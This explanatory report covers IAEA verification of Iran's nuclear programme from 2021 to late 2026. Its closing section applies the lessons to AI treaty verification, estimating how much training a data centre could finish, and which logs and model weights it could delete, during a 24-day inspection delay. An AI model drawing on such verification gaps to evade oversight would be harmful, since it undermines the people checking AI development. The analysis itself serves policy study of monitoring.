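Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, where they counted the installed cascades and checked what each was producing. About 40 cameras also stayed in place because they came under the safeguards agreement rather than the deal, as Grossi explained in World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

Inspectors could still verify the most alarming step Iran took that spring. On 13 April 2021 Iran told the agency that it would begin enriching uranium to 60% at a declared plant. Inspectors confirmed on 17 April that it had started, and samples they took on 22 April showed enrichment of up to 63%. Their visits to declared plants would not have revealed a plant that Iran had kept secret.

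The agency's figures for the uranium stockpile became slightly less certain. After the halt, inspectors could no longer measure the uranium still moving through the machines. They could verify it only once Iran had taken it out, and relied on Iran's estimates for the rest. Iran estimated that its main plant at Natanz had produced 335.7 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to up to 5% between mid-February and 21 May. Inspectors had verified 311.0 kg of this, or 93%. At Fordow they had verified 48.1 kg of an estimated 61.0 kg enriched to up to 20%, or 79%.

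These gaps were also temporary. Inspectors could measure the remaining uranium when it left the machines, and under the safeguards agreement they got a full inventory of each declared plant once a year. The IAEA could also explain why the estimated stockpile fell by almost 800 kg over the summer. Iran had used uranium enriched to 2% as feed to make uranium enriched to 5%.

The safeguards agreement gave inspectors much less information about centrifuges, because it accounts for nuclear material and an unused rotor tube contains none. Inspectors could count a centrifuge once Iran had installed it at a declared plant, but they had no right to track it from the workshop or to ask how many others the workshop had made.

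### The technical understanding of 21 February

On 11 February Grossi had warned Iran that without the extra measures the agency might be unable to recover the knowledge it needed to resume full monitoring later. He flew to Tehran, and on 21 February he and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding". It would let the agency continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months.

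The published statement has only three points and does not mention recordings. Iran and the IAEA kept the details in a secret technical annex. *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* (Davenport, 2021) takes the main terms from a statement by Iran's atomic energy organisation. Under those terms, Iran would keep recording certain information and would give it to the IAEA if Iran got sanctions relief. If the sanctions were not fully lifted within three months, Iran would erase the recordings.

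Salehi repeated the threat on state television five days later. He said the agency would have no access to the cameras for three months, and if the sanctions were still in place by then, Iran would delete the data and remove the cameras. He said the period was three months because the agency reports every quarter, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021). Three months is also the longest the agency will leave such equipment unserviced, unless the equipment regularly sends its data to Vienna.

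The IAEA later specified that the understanding covered the surveillance cameras beyond those the safeguards agreement required, the online enrichment monitor at the main Natanz plant, and a flow meter at the heavy-water plant. Inspectors would visit to service the devices and change the storage media, but the used media would stay in Iran.

The IAEA's description of who had custody of the recordings changed during 2021. In May 2021 Grossi told reporters that they remained "under the custody of the Agency" at each site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021). By September the agency was writing to Iran about media "in the custody of Iran under Agency seal". The later description is more accurate, because a seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not stop the government that controls the building from opening it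 or destroying what is inside.

### How a monitoring gap widens

The recordings were meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to equipment or material. Inspectors can count only what a country shows them, so to check whether anything is hidden, they compare that count with the total they expect from the starting stock and everything they have watched being made since. They can then ask about any shortfall. If they missed part of the production, they no longer know what total to expect.

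Suppose that inspectors have counted 500 sets of rotor parts, each enough for one centrifuge, when they lose the ability to monitor the workshops, and that the workshops can make at most 100 sets a month. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) After *N* months, Iran has between 500 sets, if the workshops made none, and 500 + 100*N*, if they ran at full capacity. The last column converts the uncertainty into cascades of 174 centrifuges, the size Iran was using for its IR-2m machines at Natanz.

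| Months unseen | Fewest sets | Most sets | Uncertainty in cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 800 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 500 | 1,100 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 500 | 1,700 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 500 | 2,000 | 8.6 |

Visits to the enrichment plants help a little. If inspectors find 700 new centrifuges installed after 12 months, Iran must have made at least 200 sets in that time. But it could have made 1,200, which would leave 1,000 sets somewhere else.

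Now suppose Iran hands over recordings that cover all 12 months, and they show that it made 60 sets a month, or 720 in total. Iran started with 500 sets and installed 700, so it should have 520 left, and inspectors can ask to see them. The recordings restore continuity of knowledge, even though nobody looked at them for a year.

If six months of recordings are missing, inspectors can count only the 360 sets recorded in the other six. Iran could have made anywhere from none to 600 more during the gap, so it should have between 160 and 760 sets left. If it shows inspectors 160, they can't tell whether the workshops were idle during the missing months or whether another 600 sets are in a warehouse. Perfect monitoring from then on would keep the uncertainty from growing but would not reduce it.

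By the figures Albright used in 2015, 600 IR-2m centrifuges could turn uranium enriched to 60% into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in about two weeks, not counting setup time. The 60% uranium was still under safeguards in 2021, so inspectors would have noticed if Iran had taken it to a secret plant. That made the gap in centrifuge monitoring less dangerous, but only while inspectors could still check the uranium.

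Real accounting is harder than this example because centrifuges break. Iran can explain a missing set by saying that the machine failed, and footage of the storage areas was one way to check. Inspectors also have to judge the highest plausible output. For heavy water, Iran told the agency in 2017 that its plant could make no more than 20 tonnes a year. At that rate, the plant would have added about 26 tonnes to the 131.4 by June 2022, if Iran used and exported none. But the plant made 7.0 tonnes in the last monitored period, which suggests that it could run somewhat faster than Iran had declared.

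### The lapse in June and the cameras at Karaj

The three months ran out on 24 May 2021 without sanctions relief. Grossi announced that he and Salehi had agreed that day to keep the recordings and continue collecting data for another month. Four days later Iran presented the arrangement as its own choice. It wrote that the technical understanding had expired and that it had decided not to extend it, but that it would refrain from erasing the data for up to a month.

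Grossi wrote on 17 June to ask what would happen after the 24th, and met Iran's deputy foreign minister the next day. On 25 June, the IAEA told its Board that Iran had not replied. Iran never gave an official answer. Iranian authorities said informally that the agency's equipment was still running, but the agency could not check because inspectors had not been able to reach the devices since 25 May.

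The most damaging loss came on 23 June, a day before the extension ran out. An incident that may have been sabotage hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. Iran said it had afterwards removed the agency's four cameras. The agency asked on 9 July and again on 12 August to see them, and inspectors saw them on 4 September. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three and sealed them without looking at the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing, and the agency asked Iran to find them and explain their absence.

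Elsewhere, the three-month limit on servicing passed on 24 August. The agency had asked for access to all its equipment that week, and Iran did not respond. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* highlighted both the missed servicing and the serious gap left by the removal of the Karaj cameras. On 7 September the agency told its Board that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge, already declining before August, had since "significantly further declined".

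Grossi returned to Tehran, and on 12 September he and Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami, agreed that inspectors could service "the identified equipment" and replace the storage media. The used media would carry an Iranian seal as well as the agency's. Inspectors serviced the equipment from 20 to 22 September, four weeks late, at every location except Karaj. They went to Karaj on 26 September to install new cameras or confirm that production had not resumed, but Iran turned them away, the IAEA reported that day.

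The agency called this a breach of the September agreement. *Iran Fails to Fully Honour Agreement on Monitoring Equipment, IAEA Says* (Murphy, 2021) reports the reply of Iran's ambassador that Karaj had never been part of it. The published sentence could support either side. It allows inspectors to service equipment, and Karaj no longer had any. But a deal to preserve continuity of knowledge made little sense if it left out the one workshop that had no cameras.

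Iran refused two more visits in October. By November, the workshop was reportedly producing again. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* linked this to the risk of gaps that would complicate monitoring if the deal were restored. Iran alleged, without evidence, that saboteurs had used the agency's cameras to plan the June attack. Gambrell (2021) reported in *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* that the agency denied this but agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a camera.

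According to the IAEA, the agreement of 15 December scheduled that examination for 19 December, with inspectors present, and gave the agency until the end of the month to put cameras back at Karaj. The agency installed the replacements that month. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) credited the agreement with averting a crisis that could have derailed the talks on restoring the nuclear deal. The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj* called it only a partial solution, since inspectors still couldn't see what any camera had recorded since February. It also noted growing concern about a "sneakout", in which Iran would advance towards a weapon out of the inspectors' sight.

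The workshop had gone six months without cameras, so the agency could not be certain that Iran had produced nothing there in that time. It could therefore never fully reconstruct how many parts Iran had made since February 2021, whatever the other recordings showed.

When Iran moved equipment to a new workshop, inspectors also needed cameras there, because those at the old site would no longer record anything useful. In early 2022 Iran moved the Karaj equipment to Natanz, where it stayed under the agency's seal for a time, Crisis Group reported. The agency could not say whether another workshop, at Esfahan, had started production, because it could not view the footage from its own cameras. On 13 April Iran told the agency that machines for making rotor tubes and bellows would start work at a new workshop that day, according to the IAEA (2022). Iran did let inspectors install cameras at its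 new workshops at Esfahan and Natanz.

### The removals of June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the Board adopted its resolution criticising Iran over the undeclared sites. In a letter of the same date, Iran told the agency that equipment going beyond the safeguards agreement "will be removed". The letter covered 27 cameras, the online enrichment monitor at Natanz and the heavy-water flow meter. Inspectors began removing the equipment the next day at a Tehran research centre and two workshops at Esfahan, and by 11 June they had removed everything installed for the deal, according to the IAEA (2022). At those first sites, they stored the cameras and recordings under agency seals.

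Grossi told reporters that this could be "a fatal blow" to reviving the deal, according to DW's *Iran removes nuclear site monitoring cameras* (2022). In its written assessment, the agency said it had already given up on recovering full continuity of knowledge for rotor tubes and bellows before the removals, because of Karaj. But it had still expected to be able to check Iran's declarations against all the other recordings if the deal returned. Without the equipment, the agency could not have full confidence that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, ore concentrate and heavy water it had produced since February 2021.

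The agency said it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks and the stored recordings remained sealed. After a longer interruption, it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". Iran did not let it reinstall the equipment in that time.

Whether inspectors could rebuild a baseline, a verified starting inventory, depends on what they need it for. Argus Media's *Iran to remove 27 IAEA cameras from nuclear facilities* (2022) reports Grossi saying in June that if the deal were revived, the agency "would not be able to advise on a baseline". By September the agency was describing how it might build one for centrifuge production. The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) summarised the plan as requiring access to extensive records, and added that inspectors would also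 have to review about a year and a half of video, if Iran ever released it. In November the IAEA (2022) still referred to a future baseline, but expected a significant effect on its ability to recover continuity of knowledge.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and parts that Iran chose to declare, compare them with production records, and use the result as a baseline good enough to detect later changes in the declared stock. But Iran would supply the records, and the agency would have little independent evidence to check them against for the periods without recordings. The new baseline could not show that Iran had declared everything, which is what governments worried about a secret plant would most want to know.

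### What the stopgap was worth

Without the February 2021 understanding, Iran's new law would probably have ended recording altogether. The understanding also gave diplomats more time than anyone had planned. Iran did not carry out its threat to erase the data in May or June 2021, and after the missed servicing in August it mostly let inspectors maintain the equipment every three months. If the deal had been restored as late as the spring of 2022, the agency would have received a large archive to work through.

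But the archive was useful only if the deal was restored. Inspectors could not use it to warn of a violation as it happened, because they would see the footage only after Iran released it. It may not have deterred much either, since a government planning to hide centrifuges would have had little to fear from a recording it could refuse to hand over.

Iran also had the only copy of the recordings, and it had said it would delete them if it did not get sanctions relief. Destroying records normally looks like an admission of guilt, but Iran had given an innocent reason in advance, so the agency could not have drawn any conclusion from a deletion about what the recordings showed. The missing storage unit at Karaj raised a similar problem, because either an explosion or someone who wanted the recording gone could have destroyed it.

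Keeping the only copy gave Iran something to bargain with. In 2022 its envoy to the agency repeated that the memory cards would stay in Iran until it resumed its commitments under the deal. Each time an arrangement ran out, Grossi had to negotiate to preserve data from the agency's own equipment. The agency estimated that the protocol and the deal's monitoring cost €9.2 million a year. Governments were still pledging money for the work in August 2021, when the agency could neither see the recordings nor reach the cameras.

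A second copy outside Iran would have removed the threat of deletion, even if the agency had promised not to open it before a deal. But Iran probably would not have agreed, because it would have had much less to trade. The arrangement was a sensible risk for three months. Its weaknesses became serious because the two sides kept it going for more than a year as a substitute for the monitoring it was supposed to preserve.

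### Partial repair and barred inspectors

On 4 March 2023 Grossi and Eslami issued another joint statement. Iran promised more information and access concerning the undeclared sites, and agreed to allow further monitoring "on a voluntary basis", with details to follow at a technical meeting. That May the agency put cameras back at centrifuge workshops, about 11 months after it had removed them. The new cameras could not show what had happened there in the meantime.

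The agency described progress under the statement as limited, and there was effectively none after May. In September 2023 the agency proposed two further voluntary measures. Iran called them "not acceptable" and offered no alternatives.

That same month Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, having recently done the same with another. Inspectors can work in a country only if its government accepts them, and the safeguards agreement lets the government withdraw that acceptance later. So Iran had not broken the agreement, but the agency complained that the way Iran had used this right directly and seriously affected inspections, especially at the enrichment plants. These were the inspections that had continued after February 2021. On 5 June 2024 the Board called on Iran to take the inspectors back. Iran replied the next day that its position would "remain as it is".

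Inspectors last serviced the cameras at the Esfahan workshops on 21 May 2024. On 8 August the agency reminded Iran of the three-month limit between service visits and asked for access on 21 August, but Iran did not reply. Ten months later, war cut inspectors off from Iran's enrichment sites altogether.

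## Did the return of UN sanctions bring inspectors back?

The return of UN sanctions on Iran on 27 September 2025 did not bring inspectors back. The sanctions returned about three months after the war that cut inspectors off, and at the start of December 2026 inspectors had still not entered any of the bombed sites. Iran signed a promise of access while the sanctions were only a threat, but cancelled it after they had returned.

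### How 65 days became 2,083

The E3 began the deal's dispute process on 14 January 2020, when they complained to the Joint Commission that Iran was breaking the deal's nuclear limits. Without extensions, the Commission's 15 days would have ended on 29 January, the ministers' 15 days on 13 February and the final review on 18 February. If one of the three had notified the Security Council that day, the sanctions would have returned on 19 March 2020.

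The participants extended the Commission's stage of the dispute process twice, the second time without an end date. The deal set no limit on extensions and left each further step to the complaining government, so the dispute did not advance automatically when a stage ended. The deadlines could prevent Iran from stalling a government that wanted to move quickly, but they did not force the three governments to act when they preferred to wait.

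The E3 had some reason to wait before using snapback. In early 2020 Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring, and snapback would have put both at risk. By 2025 Iran had stopped applying them, so the E3 had much less to lose by using snapback, but little of the monitoring it was meant to protect was left.

The E3 finally acted because Resolution 2231, and snapback with it, was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. They notified the Security Council in late August, and the sanctions returned three weeks before the resolution would have lapsed and 2,083 days after the original complaint.

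### The Cairo agreement

Inspectors had already lost access to Iran's enrichment plants by the time of that notice. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities there on 22 June, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, an unofficial Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and at the end of June it decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

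On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The new law went further than the law of December 2020, which had ended measures that Iran called voluntary, because it applied to the binding inspections that every earlier cut had left in place.

On 9 September, during the 30-day snapback countdown, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo. It set out procedures for inspections and notifications covering all of Iran's declared facilities and nuclear material, which would include the bombed plants. The procedures matched the safeguards agreement, so on paper Iran promised only what it was already required to do.

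The sanctions returned anyway. On 20 November the IAEA Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to ask Grossi for a report before each quarterly meeting. The reports were to cover Iran's centrifuges and the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of its uranium. Iran formally withdrew from the 72-day-old Cairo agreement the same day, according to Security Council Report (2025), a group that follows the Council's work.

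The timing suggests that the threat of sanctions influenced Iran more than the sanctions themselves. Iran signed the agreement while the E3 could still have stopped the process by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. But this is weak evidence, because Iran may have been buying time, and it never opened the bombed sites under the agreement. The sanctions alone also did not formally end the agreement. Iran announced its withdrawal almost eight weeks after they returned, and only when the Board acted.

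### Are the sanctions in force?

Governments disagree about whether the sanctions came back. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), Russia and China argue that the E3 lacked the legal and procedural standing to trigger snapback, and that all the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Iran agrees. Its ambassador told the Council in December 2025 that the resolution had "ceased to have any legal effect", according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

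The E3 and most of the Council maintain that snapback was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. In a United Nations transcript, the British representative says that the E3 acted because of Iran's "significant non-performance" and that six earlier resolutions are back in force. The representative dates their return to 28 September, probably because the deadline was midnight GMT, when it was still the evening of the 27th in New York.

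Whether the sanctions returned depends on whether the E3's notice was valid, which no court is likely to decide. The resolution's later expiry doesn't settle the question, because a valid notice would already have restored the sanctions by then. The E3 have the simpler case, since the resolution required notice from a participant and the Council then failed to extend the relief. But a procedural objection is easier to raise because the participants had extended the 2020 dispute indefinitely instead of concluding it.

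The dispute has left the sanctions without much of their usual means of enforcement. Russia and China could not veto the return of the old resolutions, but they can block the new decisions needed to enforce them. The 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, oversees the sanctions and works by consensus. A panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations for it.

According to a draft report that Security Council Report describes, the committee held no meetings between 27 September 2025 and 8 June 2026. It handled 13 requests to exempt money or property from asset freezes and objected to none. In each case, Russia and China apparently wrote to say they did not recognise the committee. Their opposition seems to have blocked eight proposed experts and a US update to the list of sanctions targets.

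On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate, which was due to expire nine days later. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The sanctions committee still had no chair that month (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). The dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing on who would lead its other committees in 2026, a deadlock that Massoud (2026) called a record in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. By October the United States wanted a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions instead (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

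Individual governments can still enforce the sanctions, and the UK insists that they all must. But Russia has said it will not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances". An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes an American ambassador accusing Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026 in violation of a restored resolution.

Iran has used this record against the E3. When the E3 and the United States prepared another Board resolution in September 2026, Iran called it a desperate move that showed snapback had failed, according to *Iran slams Western UN referral push as ‘desperate action’* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran has an obvious interest in saying so, but the E3 were indeed looking for another way to press Iran less than a year after bringing the sanctions back.

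### The 2026 war and the Board's votes

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran by letter that unless Iran reported on its bombed facilities and let inspectors check, the agency would be unable to conclude that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan for a second time.

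The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, and President Trump extended it indefinitely on 21 April. It has mostly held, though by June Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. That month Grossi said an interim US-Iranian deal required access for inspectors. Tehran held that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. By October the Arms Control Association was describing diplomacy as stalled.

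Support for pressure on Iran grew at the Board during this period.

| Board vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and activities | Israel attacked the next day |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asked for quarterly reports on uranium and centrifuges | Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement |
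| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Found Iran in non-compliance, according to the Arms Control Association | The bombed sites stayed closed |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Iran offered inspections only as part of a wider deal |

The sources differ on the date of the non-compliance finding. The Arms Control Association's October 2026 article puts it in June 2026, while other reports, including the IAEA text that Tabnak published, date it to 12 June 2025. The article may have the year wrong. But it links the finding to Iran's conduct after the strikes, whereas the 2025 finding concerned older questions about undeclared sites, so it may be describing a further finding in the June 2026 resolution.

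Russia, China and Niger voted against the September 2026 resolution. The Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran after the 2006 referral, but twenty years later its members disagreed over whether to discuss the country at all. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Russia and China voted against the agenda before Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The meeting could go ahead because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

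### What inspectors could see in late 2026

Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and Grossi told the Board in November that they had inspected nothing else in the previous quarter. Iran seems to be cooperating at Bushehr. In October Grossi said it had engaged constructively over the delivery of equipment to verify the plant's spent fuel before it is moved to dry storage, which is expected in early 2027.

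Grossi told the Security Council that Iran had withheld information about its facilities and access to them, whether or not the attacks had damaged them, with Bushehr the only exception.

The most serious gap is the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which the IAEA last accounted for on 13 June 2025. Iran has not said what happened to it. The agency reported in November 2026 that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material and wanted Iran to correct this "with the utmost urgency", according to Arab News. The agency's statement reflects missing information and is not evidence that Iran has moved the uranium to a weapons programme.

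Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's finding, and said it was at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Because Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, the agency had no early design information, so missing that one visit left inspectors knowing almost nothing about the plant.

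Some evidence is available from outside the sites. Grossi said in late October that the agency had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). This is reassuring about the three large plants, which the strikes destroyed or badly damaged. It is much weaker evidence about a few hundred kilograms of uranium, or about centrifuges in a building that nobody is watching.

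### Iran's conditions

Iranian officials say they will accept inspections, but their conditions have varied over time. On 9 September 2026, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that granting safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

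On 15 November the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the agency wanted access to find out how well American weapons had worked. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to JNS's *Iran*.

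Iran's terms for nuclear talks with Washington add to the list. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, a Substack article sympathetic to Iran's case, gives those terms as a formal end to the war and US agreement to Iran's demands on the naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets.

The United States and the E3 reject the claim that inspections are impossible. In a joint statement quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and, citing Grossi, said that "no current technical reason" kept inspectors out. The IAEA took a softer line in its November report, acknowledging that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and suggesting "incremental steps" towards normal inspections.

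### Why the inspectors have not returned

The sanctions may have failed to bring inspectors back because they came too late. By September 2025 Iran had hundreds of kilograms of 60% uranium, inspectors had been shut out of the enrichment plants for three months, and Iran had been under US sanctions for seven years. The E3 could also use snapback only once. After that they had no comparable penalty left, and Russia and China could veto any new one. But lateness doesn't explain why access ended in June, because inspectors were still visiting Iran's enrichment plants that spring, before the UN sanctions returned.

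The military attacks explain the timing much better. Iran had withdrawn the extra monitoring, barred experienced inspectors and ignored requests to service cameras, but the agency could still account for the uranium enriched to 60% until the day the bombing began.

Iran's fear of further attacks is also plausible. A government planning to bomb the uranium could use an inspector's report to locate it. Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد*, citing the Associated Press, reported that Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president kept threatening to strike its nuclear facilities. The Western reply that there is no technical obstacle addresses whether inspectors can enter safely, but not what might happen after they leave. Fear of attack could also explain why Iran closed the undamaged sites, since they might be the next targets. Press TV's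 *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Najafi went further, arguing that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

Fear of attack does not explain all of Iran's demands, because reparations and a statement of condemnation would not make a site safer to inspect. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a strongly anti-Iranian editorial, treats such demands as pretexts from a government with much to hide. The editorial is right that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections depend on a political statement by the IAEA. Iran's years of evasion over Varamin and Turquzabad also give grounds for suspicion.

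But Iran admitted inspectors to its declared plants for more than two decades, which is evidence against the claim that it never meant to cooperate. Iran has more often treated access as something to trade, as it did with the camera recordings in 2021. That would explain why the sites stayed closed after the April ceasefire. The attacks gave Iran a reason to shut inspectors out, and the missing uranium then put it in a position to seek large concessions for readmitting them.

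The case is not a fair test of snapback in peacetime, because the bombing came before the sanctions returned. In March 2020, inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants and Iran had no 60% uranium. If the E3 had restored the sanctions then, Iran might have backed down, or it might have ended the extra monitoring a year earlier than it did.

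## What could an AI data centre finish or erase in 24 days?

In 24 days, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, released in 2022, could do about four times as much computing as it took to train GPT-4. Its operator could then copy the finished model elsewhere and delete the original and the logs in an afternoon. Inspectors arriving on day 24 could still work out the site's computing capacity from the building, its power supply and its cooling, but they would struggle to establish what it had computed.

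### How much computing fits into 24 days

An Nvidia H100 chip can do just under 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they average 40% of that peak, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At that rate, one H100 does about 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 24 days (2,073,600 seconds). Nvidia's later B200 has a peak about 2.25 times as high.

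| Chips | FLOP in 24 days, H100 | FLOP in 24 days, B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. At the rates above, 100,000 H100s would take about six days to complete that training run, and 10,000 would take 58. The largest sites are now far bigger. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, is to have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A training run that took the older machine 100 days would take the new site about ten hours.

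Whether a data centre could break an agreement in 24 days depends on how much computing the agreement allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which limit the computing a training run may use. The strictest of the four is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development. The other three are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Building the Pause Button*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how long H100s would take to reach each limit.

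| Proposal | Training prohibited above | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,000. Under the MIRI draft, 10,000 H100s could do eight times the permitted amount of computation during the 24-day wait. Under the two loosest proposals, even 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach the limit and would get only 8% of the way there in 24 days. The MIRI draft also sets a smaller limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model, which 1,000 H100s would reach in three days.

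A 24-day delay can matter even if the training run takes longer than that, because the operator will usually have started before anyone asks for access. If a government secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s, the run takes 29 days, so inspectors who request access after the fifth day will arrive when it is over. If the run takes 289 days, they can ask as late as day 264 and still find it in progress.

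Newer chips shorten all of these times, and better training methods would too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect algorithmic progress to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities. An agreement would then have to lower its computing limit, and a developer could complete a growing share of a prohibited training run during a fixed access delay.

### How much delay an agreement can tolerate

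A secret training run is dangerous to other countries mainly if they cannot respond before it gives the cheat a lasting lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a pause between two rival countries, in which the country that is six months behind secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. It needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it resumes two years later, because both countries have kept adding chips and a secret project has more to work with.

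In Gan's example, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides as long as they have at least 6.89 months to respond. With less time, monitoring would cost them more than the agreement is worth to them. The catch-up time falls below this threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

Any delay in responding comes out of this time. A 24-day wait for access, about 0.8 months, would end the agreement roughly three months earlier, interpolating between Gan's figures. That loss matters, but the agreement could still be worthwhile. A seven-month wait, like the one before inspectors reached Varamin in 2020, would leave only five months to respond even at the start, so the agreement would not be worth signing.

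These numbers are illustrative. Gan takes several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes others, including how much each country values an agreement. The result also depends on how evenly matched the countries are. If the trailing country has as many chips as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and a 24-day delay would use up almost a fifth of that time.

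### What would be left on day 24

Uranium particles survived years of cleaning in Iran, but a training run leaves no comparable residue. Inspectors would have to rely on several kinds of evidence, some of which would last much longer than others.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | What inspectors could establish on day 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power supply and cooling | Years | How many chips the site could support |
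| Electricity records | Years, if the supplier keeps them | Roughly how heavily the operator used the site |
| Chips | Until the operator moves them | How many are there now |
| Purchase and customs records | Years, often with copies abroad | How many chips the owner obtained legally |
| Logs and code | Until someone deletes them, which takes minutes | Whatever the operator chose to keep |
| Model weights | Until someone deletes them, which takes minutes | What any remaining model can do |
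| Staff testimony | Years | What people worked on, if they can speak freely |

Large data centres are hard to disguise because of the heat they produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to estimate how much power a site can use. An inspector inside the building could estimate this more accurately. Power capacity limits how many chips the site can run, which limits how much computing it can do.

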